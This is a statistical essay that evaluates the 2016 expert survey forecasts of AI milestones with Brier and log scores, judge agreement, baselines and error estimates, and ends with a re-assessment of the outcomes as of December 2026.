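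Rounding makes the score more sensitive to these disputes, which is a better reason to avoid it than its small effect on the score itself. The range of scores is 0.125 wide with rounded forecasts and 0.073 with straight lines, mainly because the essay and translation forecasts were between 35% and 38% before Levermore rounded them down to 10%. With straight lines, the researchers score slightly better than someone who always says 50%, even under the most lenient judge.

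The number of milestones met is a poor guide to the score. The top of Levermore's 90% interval was 15 milestones. If AI had really met that many, his score could have been 0.24 or 0.34, depending on whether the five extra milestones included the four unmet ones with 50% forecasts.

### Do more judges help?

Alexander calls the grading "hard and subjective". He mentions three judges, who all agreed that AI had met the poker milestone, but he doesn't report how often they agreed overall. The two tables in his article list different outcomes for transcription and video from a new angle. With Levermore's rounded forecasts, the tables give scores of 0.24 and 0.19.

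It is possible to estimate how far Alexander and Levermore agreed before they compared notes. Alexander named five milestones that he had judged differently: StarCraft, explaining moves, transcription, translation and the essay. (The objections to sorting and Python were Stein-Perlman's.) If the two agreed on everything else, they agreed on 27 of 32, or 84.4%. That sounds high, but most milestones were obviously unmet. Levermore had ten met and Alexander 11, so they would have agreed on 55.9% even if each had assigned his verdicts at random. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

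κ = (0.844 − 0.559)/(1 − 0.559) = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.65 is decent. Even so, the score is 0.19 using Levermore's first list and 0.24 using Alexander's.

After the judges discussed their verdicts, they disagreed only on the essay, and their agreement (kappa) rose to 0.93. Some of that increase came from correcting real mistakes, such as Alexander's memory of the transcription standard, but the rest shows only that each judge was willing to be persuaded. Judges should therefore record their verdicts separately and measure agreement before discussing them.

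Forecasting questions with carefully written criteria have lower error rates. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Other agents searched the web for the answers in January 2026. Three agents judged each question, and a fourth, using a different model, voted on the 131 questions (8.7%) where the three disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the answers by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have thrown out as impossible to answer. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

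At that rate, one or two of the survey's 32 outcomes would be wrong, which could change the score by up to 0.05. The true number of errors is probably higher, because Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that their checking agents rated "great" for clarity, while the survey's milestones came with no rules for deciding outcomes. They also found that some of the hardest questions required verifying that something had not happened when the event would have received little coverage. A judge who marks an obscure milestone as unmet has to do the same, and then decide whether a lab could have met it even if none did.

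Their results are also a reason for some caution about adding more judges. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. Similar judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. Three people who all rely on news coverage would agree about Angry Birds, but that wouldn't be evidence about what a lab could do.

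### Giving an outcome a probability

Instead of choosing yes or no, a judge can say that AI has met a milestone with probability r. The expected Brier penalty then has the same form as a forecaster's own expected penalty, with r in place of the forecaster's true belief:

(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

If the judge thinks it 60% likely that AI had met the essay milestone, a 10% forecast gets a score of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. The squared distance between the forecast and the judge's probability accounts for 0.25 of this. The other 0.24 comes from the judge's doubt and is the same for every forecaster.

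Treating r as the outcome and using (p − r)² alone lowers everyone's score, although it ranks forecasters in the same order on the same milestones. If all seven disputed milestones get r = 50%, the rounded forecasts score 0.145 by this method, compared with an expected score of 0.20. Comparing 0.145 with the familiar 0.25 for always saying 50% would exaggerate the forecasts' advantage, because always saying 50% scores 0.195 by the same method.

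The expected score of 0.20 is more informative than the range of 0.14 to 0.26. The disputes aren't independent, because a judge who reads one milestone's wording strictly will probably read the others strictly too. This makes extreme scores more likely than they would be if each dispute were an independent coin flip. In that case, the standard deviation would be 0.028, and the score would exceed 0.25 only if all five disputed milestones with 10% forecasts were judged leniently, which would have a 3% chance.

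### Correcting for known error rates

Weather forecasters have a similar problem because their instruments are imperfect. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* is a typical title in that field, and *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats the distinction between the unobserved truth and the recorded observation as fundamental to scoring. If the error rates of the record are known, one can adjust the penalties so that they are right on average. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Let a be the chance that a judge misses a milestone that AI has met, and b the chance that a judge wrongly counts an unmet one. Write S₁ for the usual penalty if met, (1 − p)², and S₀ for the usual penalty if unmet, p². The corrected penalties are

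judged met: [(1 − b)S₁ − aS₀]/(1 − a − b)

judged unmet: [(1 − a)S₀ − bS₁]/(1 − a − b)

Suppose labs never demonstrate a fifth of the tasks that are feasible, and every demonstration is genuine, so a is 20% and b is zero. The correction then gives a 10% forecast 1.01 instead of 0.81 when the judge sees a demonstration, and still 0.01 when there is none. For a feasible task, the average is 0.8 × 1.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.81, the score a judge who knew the truth would give. The same correction would raise Levermore's 0.21 to 0.24. But it assumes that the hidden successes are spread evenly over the forecasts. Three of the four that Levermore had in mind had 50% forecasts, so they would not change his score.

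The correction also makes the score noisier, because it divides the difference between the two penalties by 1 − a − b. If both error rates were 20%, changing a single verdict on a 10% forecast would shift the score by 0.042 instead of 0.025. If the error rates add up to 100%, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The error rates for the survey's outcomes are unknown. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses two records of past weather and, because it is uncertain which is better, treats each as the truth in turn. Treating just Alexander's first list as the truth shows how badly this can work with 32 milestones. By that standard, Levermore's first list missed three of the 11 met milestones and wrongly included two of the 21 unmet ones. Correcting Levermore's first score of 0.19 for those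 error rates gives 0.16, but the score on Alexander's list is 0.24, so the correction goes in the wrong direction. It fails because all three misses happened to have 10% forecasts, while the formula assumes that misses are equally likely at every forecast.

Liu and Chen also show that three judges can reveal their average error rates without anyone knowing the truth. If q is the share of milestones that AI has really met, the shares that one judge, two judges and all three judges call met should be

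q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

q(1 − a)² + (1 − q)b²

q(1 − a)³ + (1 − q)b³

These three equations have three unknowns, and they have a single solution once we know whether q is above or below a half. In a large forecasting competition, scores calculated this way came close to the participants' actual average Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the same idea to forecasts whose outcomes are known only after a year. The method requires both many questions and judges whose errors are independent, and the survey has neither.

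### Leaving out the unclear milestones

Forecasting sites usually cancel questions they can't settle. One such site, Metaculus, has cancelled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues' figures. Cancelling the seven disputed milestones would remove 22% of the survey, and the remaining 25 would have a Brier score of 0.154, much better than 0.21.

Most of that improvement is a selection effect. People dispute whether a milestone has been met when AI has come close to it. In 2023, for example, nobody was arguing about whether a robot could outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres. Excluding disputed milestones therefore removes near misses and narrow successes but keeps all the milestones that AI was nowhere near reaching, which the researchers had correctly thought unlikely.

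The bias can also make forecasters look worse than they were. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 30% chance and AI meets 30 of them. If judges dispute half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, and the disputed milestones are dropped, 15 successes and 63 failures remain. The share met is then 19%, and a forecaster who correctly said 30% looks overconfident. Dropping a milestone is safe only if the reason is unrelated to how close AI came to meeting it, for instance if someone had rejected the Python milestone in 2016 because "given only" was ambiguous. In practice, few people notice such ambiguities until a system meets one reading and not the other.

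### Writing the criteria first

Later surveys have used questions that are easier to settle. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked for the best score that AI would achieve by December 31, 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems. The answer is a published number, so there is little to argue about. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the wording in the 2016 survey was "every task". The newer definition is still hard to check, but a single exception can't decide the outcome.

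Levermore suggested asking what will happen instead of what will be feasible. This would remove the Angry Birds problem from the scoring, but forecasters would then have to predict which tasks labs will care about as well as what AI can do. A researcher might be good at one and poor at the other, and the score would not distinguish the two skills.

Judges can write down how they will apply the 2016 survey's questions before they look at any system. For the essay, they might require that history teachers who don't know the author give high grades to at least half of 20 essays, with no human choosing the best attempts. Such a rule would make different judges agree more often, but the judges would have chosen the number of essays and the threshold themselves, and nobody can now ask the 2016 respondents whether they had something easier in mind. Judges should also work from the survey's full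 wording. Alexander's table describes the laundry milestone as folding "as well as the best humans", while the survey asked only for the median clothing store employee.

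## Did the forecasts beat simple baselines?

A Brier score of 0.21 is hard to judge by itself, because the score depends on how predictable the milestones were. If AI had met none of them, anyone who said 5% every time would have scored almost zero. Forecasts are therefore usually compared with a simple baseline scored on the same questions, but Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises, found that most of them don't allow this comparison. It is possible for the 2016 survey. On Levermore's 2023 outcomes, the researchers beat every baseline he tried, but at best tied with one he left out, which gives every milestone the same probability.

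### Always saying 50%, and answering at random

Levermore compared the researchers' score of 0.21 with the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, and the 0.33 they would average by picking each probability at random between 0% and 100%. A reader of his post objected that random predictions would score 0.25, whether one always said 50% or flipped a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, which would mean the researchers had done only slightly better than chance. Levermore replied that the coin flipper would score 0.5, and the reader conceded. Levermore added that choosing at random among the survey's three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, would score 0.36.

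One formula produces all four numbers. If the guesses average 50% and have nothing to do with the outcomes, then

expected Brier score = 0.25 + variance of the guesses

| Way of guessing | Variance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Any probability from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.107 | 0.36 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Levermore calculated the random-guessing score of 0.36 correctly, but the reader's baseline of always predicting 50% is better. Random guessing is easy to beat because it is penalized for giving confident probabilities without any knowledge behind them. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* says a forecaster with no idea "really should predict 50%". Random guessing also doesn't represent careless answers to the survey well, because the survey supplied the three probabilities and respondents filled in the years.

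### Moving every forecast sooner or later

Levermore also scored versions of the forecasts in which all the predicted times were longer or shorter by the same factor. The actual forecasts did better than any of these versions, and he concluded that the researchers had the pace about right.

Anyone can redo this calculation from Levermore's table of medians. Multiplying every forecast year by 1.5 and checking at 5.5 years is the same as reading the original forecasts at 3.7 years. At that point, about 18 milestones haven't reached the year by which they were given a 10% chance of happening, so the result depends on the probability assigned to them. Levermore's stated rule was to round them up to 10%, but his published scores for the later forecasts fit 0%.

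| Forecasts | Published | Below 10% counts as 10% | Below 10% counts as 0% | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.246 |

(The post gives 0.26 in its summary and 0.27 further down. The last column holds a forecast at 90% once its 90% year has passed.)

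The published figure of 0.29 for forecasts 1.5 times sooner doesn't follow from the table of medians under either rule. The revision of two outcomes didn't cause the error, because the first version of Levermore's post has a similar gap. The figure there is 0.26 or 0.27, but the outcomes at the time give 0.23.

His conclusion still holds, but less strongly. The unshifted forecasts do best in every column, but with straight lines a 20% change in pace barely worsens the score, from 0.216 to 0.218 if everything is later and to 0.222 if everything is sooner. The test is better at ruling out a very different pace than at confirming the exact one. It also can't show whether the researchers knew which milestones would come first, since all five versions put the milestones in the same order.

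### One probability for every milestone

To test that, one needs a baseline with the right pace and no opinion about individual milestones. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met, which is 28%. A forecaster who took that average and gave 28% to poker, laundry, theorems and everything else would have a Brier score of

10/32 × (1 − 0.281)² + 22/32 × 0.281² = 0.216

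AI actually met ten, or 31%, and saying 31% throughout would have scored 0.215. No single probability can do better than that.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, rounded | 0.2125 | 0.646 |
| Researchers, straight lines | 0.2163 | 0.626 |
| 28% for every milestone | 0.2158 | 0.623 |
| 31% for every milestone | 0.2148 | 0.621 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

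The researchers' rounded forecasts beat the flat 28% forecast by 0.003 on the Brier score but lose to it on the log score. Their straight-line forecasts lose very slightly on both. The log score penalizes the rounded forecasts more heavily because six of the milestones that AI met had a forecast of only 10%, and the penalty for each is 2.30.

A *skill score* expresses such comparisons as a percentage:

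skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 100% means a perfect forecast, and 0% means no improvement on the baseline. The rounded forecasts have a skill of 15% relative to always saying 50%, but only 1.5% relative to always saying 28%. With straight lines, the skill relative to always saying 28% is −0.2%. Almost all of the researchers' advantage over the 50% baseline therefore came from knowing that well under half of the milestones would be met, and their views about which ones would be met added almost nothing to the score.

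That still has some value, because in 2016 it was not obvious that the right number was closer to nine than to two or twenty, and the flat 28% comes from the researchers' own answers.

### Splitting the score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that a Brier score can be divided exactly into calibration, discrimination and a part that depends only on how common the event was. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Put the milestones into groups that share a forecast, and let nₖ be the size of a group, pₖ its forecast and fₖ the share of it that AI met. With N milestones in total and an overall share met of f̄,

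calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − f̄)²

base-rate term = f̄(1 − f̄)

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate term

Calibration error is zero if the share of milestones that AI met equals the forecast in every group. Discrimination is larger when that share varies more between groups, and it lowers the score. The base-rate term is the score someone would get by forecasting the overall share met for every milestone. Levermore's rounding makes the calculation easy because it leaves only three groups.

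| Forecast | Milestones | Share met | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 25% | 0.0169 | 0.0029 |
| 50% | 7 | 43% | 0.0011 | 0.0029 |
| 90% | 1 | 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0148 |
| All | 32 | 31% | 0.0183 | 0.0206 |

Siegert calls a forecast useful if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error, since only then does it beat the base rate. The researchers' forecasts meet this standard by 0.002, with discrimination of 0.0206 and calibration error of 0.0183. Including the base-rate term of 0.2148, their overall score is 0.0183 − 0.0206 + 0.2148 = 0.2125. Their discrimination is about a tenth of the maximum possible, which equals the base-rate term.

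The discrimination term ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who says 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't. This forecaster gets the best possible discrimination score and the worst possible calibration score. The researchers' forecasts don't have this problem, because the share of milestones met rises with the forecast probability.

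The only evidence that the researchers' rounded forecasts beat a flat one is their correct forecast about poker, which is alone in its group and accounts for 72% of the discrimination. Without poker, discrimination on the other 31 milestones falls to 0.006, while the calibration error stays at 0.019. The researchers then score 0.219, which is worse than the 0.206 they would get by forecasting the true frequency for those milestones every time.

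Small groups also inflate both calibration error and discrimination. If 24 milestones each have a 10% chance, the share met will usually differ from 10% by luck, and the formula counts the difference as calibration error. Luck also adds to the differences between groups, which the formula counts as discrimination. Siegert describes a correction by Ferro and Fricker that subtracts an estimate of this effect. It lowers the researchers' calibration error from 0.018 to 0.003 and their discrimination from 0.021 to 0.013, and raises the base-rate term to 0.222.

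The corrected calibration error is reassuring because it suggests that most of the apparent miscalibration could be noise. The corrected discrimination is less reassuring. The method can't correct a group with one member, because a single outcome doesn't show the spread, so poker's contribution is uncorrected. Without poker, the corrected discrimination on the remaining milestones is −0.003. True discrimination can't be negative, and an estimate below zero means that the groups differed by less than luck alone would produce on average.

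### Shuffling the forecasts

Levermore tried to test whether the researchers knew which areas of AI would progress fastest by shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones, so that laundry might get the forecast for poker. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the originals. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers did know.

But he did only one shuffle, and it was a rather unlucky one. The average over all possible shuffles can be calculated without doing any of them. Shuffling leaves the average forecast, p̄, and the average squared forecast unchanged, and breaks any link between forecasts and outcomes, so the average score is

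mean of p² + f̄ − 2 × p̄ × f̄ = 0.0875 + 0.3125 − 2 × 0.2125 × 0.3125 = 0.267

About one shuffle in six scores as badly as Levermore's or worse. The shuffles' scores have a standard deviation of 0.034, so the researchers' 0.2125 is 1.6 standard deviations better than the shuffles' average. By exact count, 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the researchers. Using straight lines instead of rounding reduces the gap to 1.3 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the researchers had some ability to tell the milestones apart, and it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

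Shuffled forecasts are also easier to beat than a flat forecast. The rounded forecasts average 21%, and a forecast of 21% for every milestone would score 0.225. The shuffled score is 0.042 higher because it includes the variance of the forecasts. Uninformative variation raised the random guesser's score to 0.33 in the same way. A group could therefore beat most shuffles and still score worse than a flat forecast.

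Another way to test the order is to pair each milestone that AI met with each one that it didn't. In 65% of the 220 pairs, counting ties as half, the researchers had given the higher straight-line forecast to the milestone that AI met. Guessing would average 50%. The difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, so chance could explain it, as with the shuffle test.

The evidence about areas of AI is weaker than either of these results suggests. Seventeen of the milestones mainly involve language, speech, images or code, and the other 15 involve games, robots, mathematics and science, or music.

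| Area | Milestones | Average forecast, straight lines | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech, images, code | 17 | 27% | 9 (53%) |
| Games | 7 | 47% | 1 (14%) |
| Robots, mathematics and science, music | 8 | 16% | 0 |

The researchers were most optimistic about the games milestones, but AI met only the one for poker. On average, they gave the 15 milestones outside language, speech, images and code a 31% chance, slightly higher than the 27% they gave the 17 milestones within those areas. Levermore noticed the same pattern, but it is hard to reconcile with his interpretation of the shuffle.

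Someone who had said 50% for the 17 milestones in the first row and 10% for the other 15 would have scored 0.16. It would be unfair to hold the researchers to that standard, because the right areas are easy to choose in 2023, with hindsight. But the score shows that the milestones were not inherently unpredictable, and that a forecaster with one correct idea about the direction of the field could have comfortably beaten the flat forecast.

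### How much of this is luck?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool of questions that could have been asked. The method is for tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for forecasts. If sᵢ is the penalty on milestone i and s̄ is the average penalty, the standard error of the average is

√[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

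For Levermore's 32 penalties this comes to 0.054, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.32. The interval is wide because most penalties are either 0.01 or 0.81. AI Impacts didn't choose the milestones at random, so the interval is only a rough guide to what a different list of milestones might have given.

Miller also recommends comparing two forecasters question by question rather than by their averages, because both usually find the same questions hard. To compare the researchers with a baseline, one subtracts the baseline's penalty from theirs on each milestone and applies the formula to the differences.

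| Researchers compared with | Difference in Brier score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 28% for every milestone | −0.003 | 0.035 |
| 50% for every milestone | −0.038 | 0.054 |
| Their own forecasts, 1.5 times later | −0.030 | 0.035 |

(The last row counts chances below 10% as 10%.) The researchers' lead over the flat 28% is about a tenth of its standard error, and it would take around 13,000 milestones to distinguish a lead of that size from noise. The 32 milestones are too few even to establish that the researchers beat someone who always says 50%, which would take about 260. The researchers may still have had some skill, because 32 yes-or-no outcomes can't distinguish a modest amount of skill from none.

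### Related milestones

These standard errors are too small because they treat each milestone as an independent test. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones, and OpenAI released it about three months before Levermore's cut-off.

If OpenAI had delayed its release until the spring of 2023 and no other system had met those five milestones first, three of the 10% forecasts would have changed from misses to successes, and the researchers' Brier score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.21. (The other two milestones had 50% forecasts, which score the same either way.) The flat 28% would have scored 0.15. Changing one company's release date therefore moves the researchers' score by 0.075, which is more than the standard error.

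Miller's method for related questions sorts them into groups and allows the penalties within each group to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. For the survey, sorting the milestones into seven subjects (language and code, speech, images, games, robots, mathematics and science, music) raises the standard error only from 0.054 to 0.056. The 12 language and code milestones include the researchers' worst misses, but also six that AI had not met and that the researchers had rightly thought unlikely, so the high and low penalties largely cancel out.

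This result isn't reassuring, because the method needs many groups to be reliable and there are only seven, one of which holds more than a third of the milestones. By a rough calculation, if the penalties on the 12 language and code milestones had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, and all the others were independent, the 32 milestones would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about ten, and the standard error would rise to 0.095. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the ChatGPT example suggests that it isn't close to zero.

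*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast, also assumes that its questions are independent. Its developers acknowledge that correlated questions could make them overstate their confidence, but are somewhat reassured because their questions come from many different fields. That reassurance doesn't apply to the survey, since all its milestones are about progress in AI.

### Baselines that use time

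A flat 28% baseline works at only one time horizon. A baseline for a survey about dates should ideally give a probability for any year, and the simplest way to do that is to assume that every milestone has the same constant chance of being reached each year.

One natural baseline is to answer "ten years" for every milestone, meaning a 50% chance within ten years. This is a cruder version of the stock answers that Alexander suspected respondents of giving. If the yearly chance is constant, it implies a 32% chance within 5.5 years, which is almost exactly the share of milestones that AI met. Its Brier score is 0.215, so someone who knew nothing about the tasks could have tied with the researchers by giving this answer for all 32.

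However, this depends on the shape of the curve as well as the median. With the slower start that respondents usually expected, the chance at 5.5 years is 14%, and "ten years for everything" scores 0.245. Any constant-chance forecast with a median between about nine and twelve years would have beaten the researchers' straight-line score of 0.216. Applying the thirty years of Platt's Law to every task would have scored 0.252, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

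Laplace's rule of succession tries to avoid picking a number. If an event hasn't happened in T trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(T + 2) on the next one. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that the answer depends on what one calls a trial. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of another ten quiet years is 67% if each trial is a decade and 52% if each trial is a year. Their version removes the dependence. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is

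t / (T + t)

Researchers have been working on AI since about 1956, so T was 60 years at the time of the survey. Each milestone then has a 5.5/65.5, or 8%, chance of being reached within 5.5 years of the survey, which gives a Brier score of 0.267. Sevilla and Erdil published their formula after the survey, but this hardly matters, because Laplace's original rule with yearly trials also gives 8%.

Laplace's rule gave the milestones far too low a chance, which is unusual for this rule. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that it typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts from a 50% chance in the first period. The likely reason for the low estimates here, which a commenter on that post points out, is that the rule ignores improvements in technology. It counts a year of work in 1960 as much against the milestones as a year of work in 2015, although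 the computers of 1960 had no chance of transcribing speech.

Starting the count later helps, but the result then depends on the start year. Counting from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest, gives 58% and a score of 0.286. To get the true 31%, the count would have to start in 2004, a year with no particular event to justify it. The *Limitations* post recommends averaging several plausible start years when no single one stands out. Averaging 1956 and 2012 gives 33% and a score of 0.215, though the close match is probably luck.

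Another baseline comes from how earlier technology forecasts turned out. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel later judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Even if half had come true within those 33 years, a constant yearly chance would mean only 11% within 5.5 years. Using 11% as the baseline forecast gives a score of 0.256.

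| Baseline | Chance by 5.5 years | Brier score | Available in 2016? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% for every milestone | 31% | 0.215 | No, uses the outcomes |
| Ten years, constant yearly chance | 32% | 0.215 | Yes |
| Researchers' expected count | 28% | 0.216 | Yes, from their answers |
| Ten years, respondents' usual curve | 14% | 0.245 | Yes, from their answers |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | Yes |
| Thirty years, constant yearly chance | 12% | 0.252 | Yes |
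| Kahn and Wiener's success rate | 11% | 0.256 | Yes |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 8% | 0.267 | Yes |
| Laplace's rule from 2012 | 58% | 0.286 | Yes |

The researchers' scores of 0.2125 and 0.216 are better than or about equal to everything in the table. Someone in 2016 could have written down any of these baselines except the first, but had no good way of knowing that ten years would do better than thirty, or that Laplace's rule would fail. Picking the best baseline afterwards relies on hindsight, so it would be unfair to say that the researchers lost to "ten years for everything" when several equally simple rules did much worse. The researchers' expected count is the fairest comparison because it follows from their own answers, so nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

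## How do the forecasts score now that ten years have passed?

In May and June 2016, half of the respondents said how likely each milestone was to be feasible within ten years. Anyone can now score those answers without fitting a curve. On outcomes as of December 2026, their Brier score is 0.26 if all disputed milestones count as unmet and 0.35 if they all count as met. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the researchers' ten-year forecasts did no better than that and probably did worse. Their largest misses were two mathematics milestones, each given a 5% chance.

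These scores are new calculations from the medians that AI Impacts published, not results from the literature. They depend on provisional judgements about whether each milestone has been met.

### Why an unmet milestone is not yet final

The last ten-year forecasts came due in late June 2026. Milestones that AI has met are settled, but unmet ones stay open for another year, because a task counts as "feasible" if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. For example, if a lab starts on the LEGO milestone in July 2026 and succeeds in May 2027, the task was feasible when the ten years ended.

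The survey asked whether a lab could do the task within a year, so a success within that year counts, even if it depends on a discovery made in the autumn of 2026 and few people would have called the task feasible in June. New demonstrations can therefore turn unmet milestones into met ones until mid-2027, but a met milestone should become unmet only if the evidence for it is reassessed.

### The outcomes in December 2026

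The last column of the table is a judgement based on publicly known systems, not on tests that followed the survey's exact wording. "Disputed" means reasonable judges could disagree on whether the milestone has been met. AI has met part of the wording for some of these milestones, and for others the required comparison with people is missing.

| Milestone | Median chance within ten years | Levermore, February 2023 | December 2026 |
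|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 90% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Met | Met |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 70% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Transcribe speech | 65% | Met | Met |
| Imitate a Taylor Swift song | 60% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Unmet | Unmet |
| Fold laundry | 55% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Group images of unseen objects | 50% | Met | Met |
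| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | Met | Met |
| Answer factoid questions | 50% | Met | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | Met | Met |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Met | Met |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 50% | Met | Met |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 50% | Unmet | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 50% | Unmet | Disputed |
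| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | Met | Met |
| Telephone banking | 40% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Beat Atari novices after 20 minutes' training | 40% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 30% | Met | Disputed |
| Translate speech using subtitled films | 30% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 30% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Top 40 song | 27.5% | Unmet | Disputed |
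| High-school history essay | 25% | Unmet | Met |
| Recognize an object seen once | 25% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Play a random computer game | 25% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 20% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Find the laws of a virtual world | 20% | Unmet | Disputed |
| Win at Go with human-scale practice | 10% | Unmet | Unmet |
| Publishable theorems | 5% | Unmet | Met |
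| Putnam mathematics competition | 5% | Unmet | Met |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 1% | Unmet | Unmet |

That makes 13 met, 16 disputed and three unmet.

**Mathematics.** The Putnam milestone requires AI to perform as well as the best human entrants. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. The theorem milestone is harder. As late as July 2024, the notable achievement Grace and colleagues could cite was a silver medal for DeepMind's AlphaProof at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the end of 2026, AI systems were regularly producing proofs of open conjectures that were worth publishing in leading journals.

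A strict judge could raise two objections to counting the theorem milestone as met. Much of the best evidence comes from the second half of 2026, so it counts only if the extra year is allowed. The wording also includes "generating the theorems to prove", whereas mathematicians had posed most of the famous problems that AI solved. The second objection is more serious, though a system that finds a long new proof usually has to come up with many intermediate results by itself. "Met" seems the better verdict, but the choice affects the scores a lot, so the scores below show both.

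Levermore counted the essay milestone as unmet only because of his cut-off date. The milestone requires the essay to "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 these looked for copied text, which is presumably what the respondents had in mind, but many schools now use software that looks for AI writing. Translation was borderline in 2023, and current models are clearly better than an untrained bilingual person in most popular languages.

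It is less clear whether AI has met the reading-aloud milestone. Synthetic voices often fool ordinary listeners, but the milestone requires that an expert listener be unable to tell the recording from a voice actor's. The Taylor Swift milestone similarly requires that experienced listeners be unable to tell the song from a new one by the artist. For the Top 40 milestone, the song only has to be good enough to reach the chart. In November 2025 a song credited to Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but topping that chart takes far fewer buyers than reaching the Top 40.

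**Games.** In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set, but the milestone covers all Atari games, and there are hundreds. For the 20-minute Atari milestone, the usual research benchmark allows two hours of play, six times the milestone's limit. The StarCraft milestone requires a system to work from "a video of the screen", whereas AlphaStar received data from the game itself. A leading lab could very likely win at Angry Birds if it tried for a year, but that was already the argument in 2023, and it doesn't show that a system has won.

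Several companies have shown robots folding clothes, but the laundry milestone also requires the speed of the median clothing store employee, and speed has been the weak point. A humanoid robot reportedly ran the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 faster than the human world record. If the reported time is right, the milestone of beating the fastest human runners over 5 km is very likely met, although the robot wasn't racing them. The LEGO milestone is further off because the robot must be able to assemble any set with non-specialized hardware.

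Most of the remaining disputes are about milestones that depend on a comparison researchers rarely make. For example, to meet the milestone on translating a newly discovered language, an AI must translate it as well as a team of human experts who have the same single bilingual document. Current models could plausibly do this, but without the comparison, there is only weak support for a verdict.

### The ten-year score

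The 16 disputed milestones are all unmet on a strict reading and all met on a lenient one. On a mixed reading, the nine that involve language, sound, images or science are met, and the seven that involve games or robots are not. The mixed reading is probably the closest to the truth, because general-purpose models have improved most on the kinds of tasks those nine involve.

The researchers' ten-year medians add up to 12.9 milestones, or 40% of the 32, so the flat baseline is to say 40% for everything.

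| Reading | Milestones met | Researchers' Brier score | Flat 40% | Researchers' log score | Flat 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13 | 0.261 | 0.241 | 0.780 | 0.675 |
| Mixed | 22 | 0.354 | 0.296 | 0.984 | 0.785 |
| Lenient | 29 | 0.347 | 0.338 | 0.956 | 0.871 |

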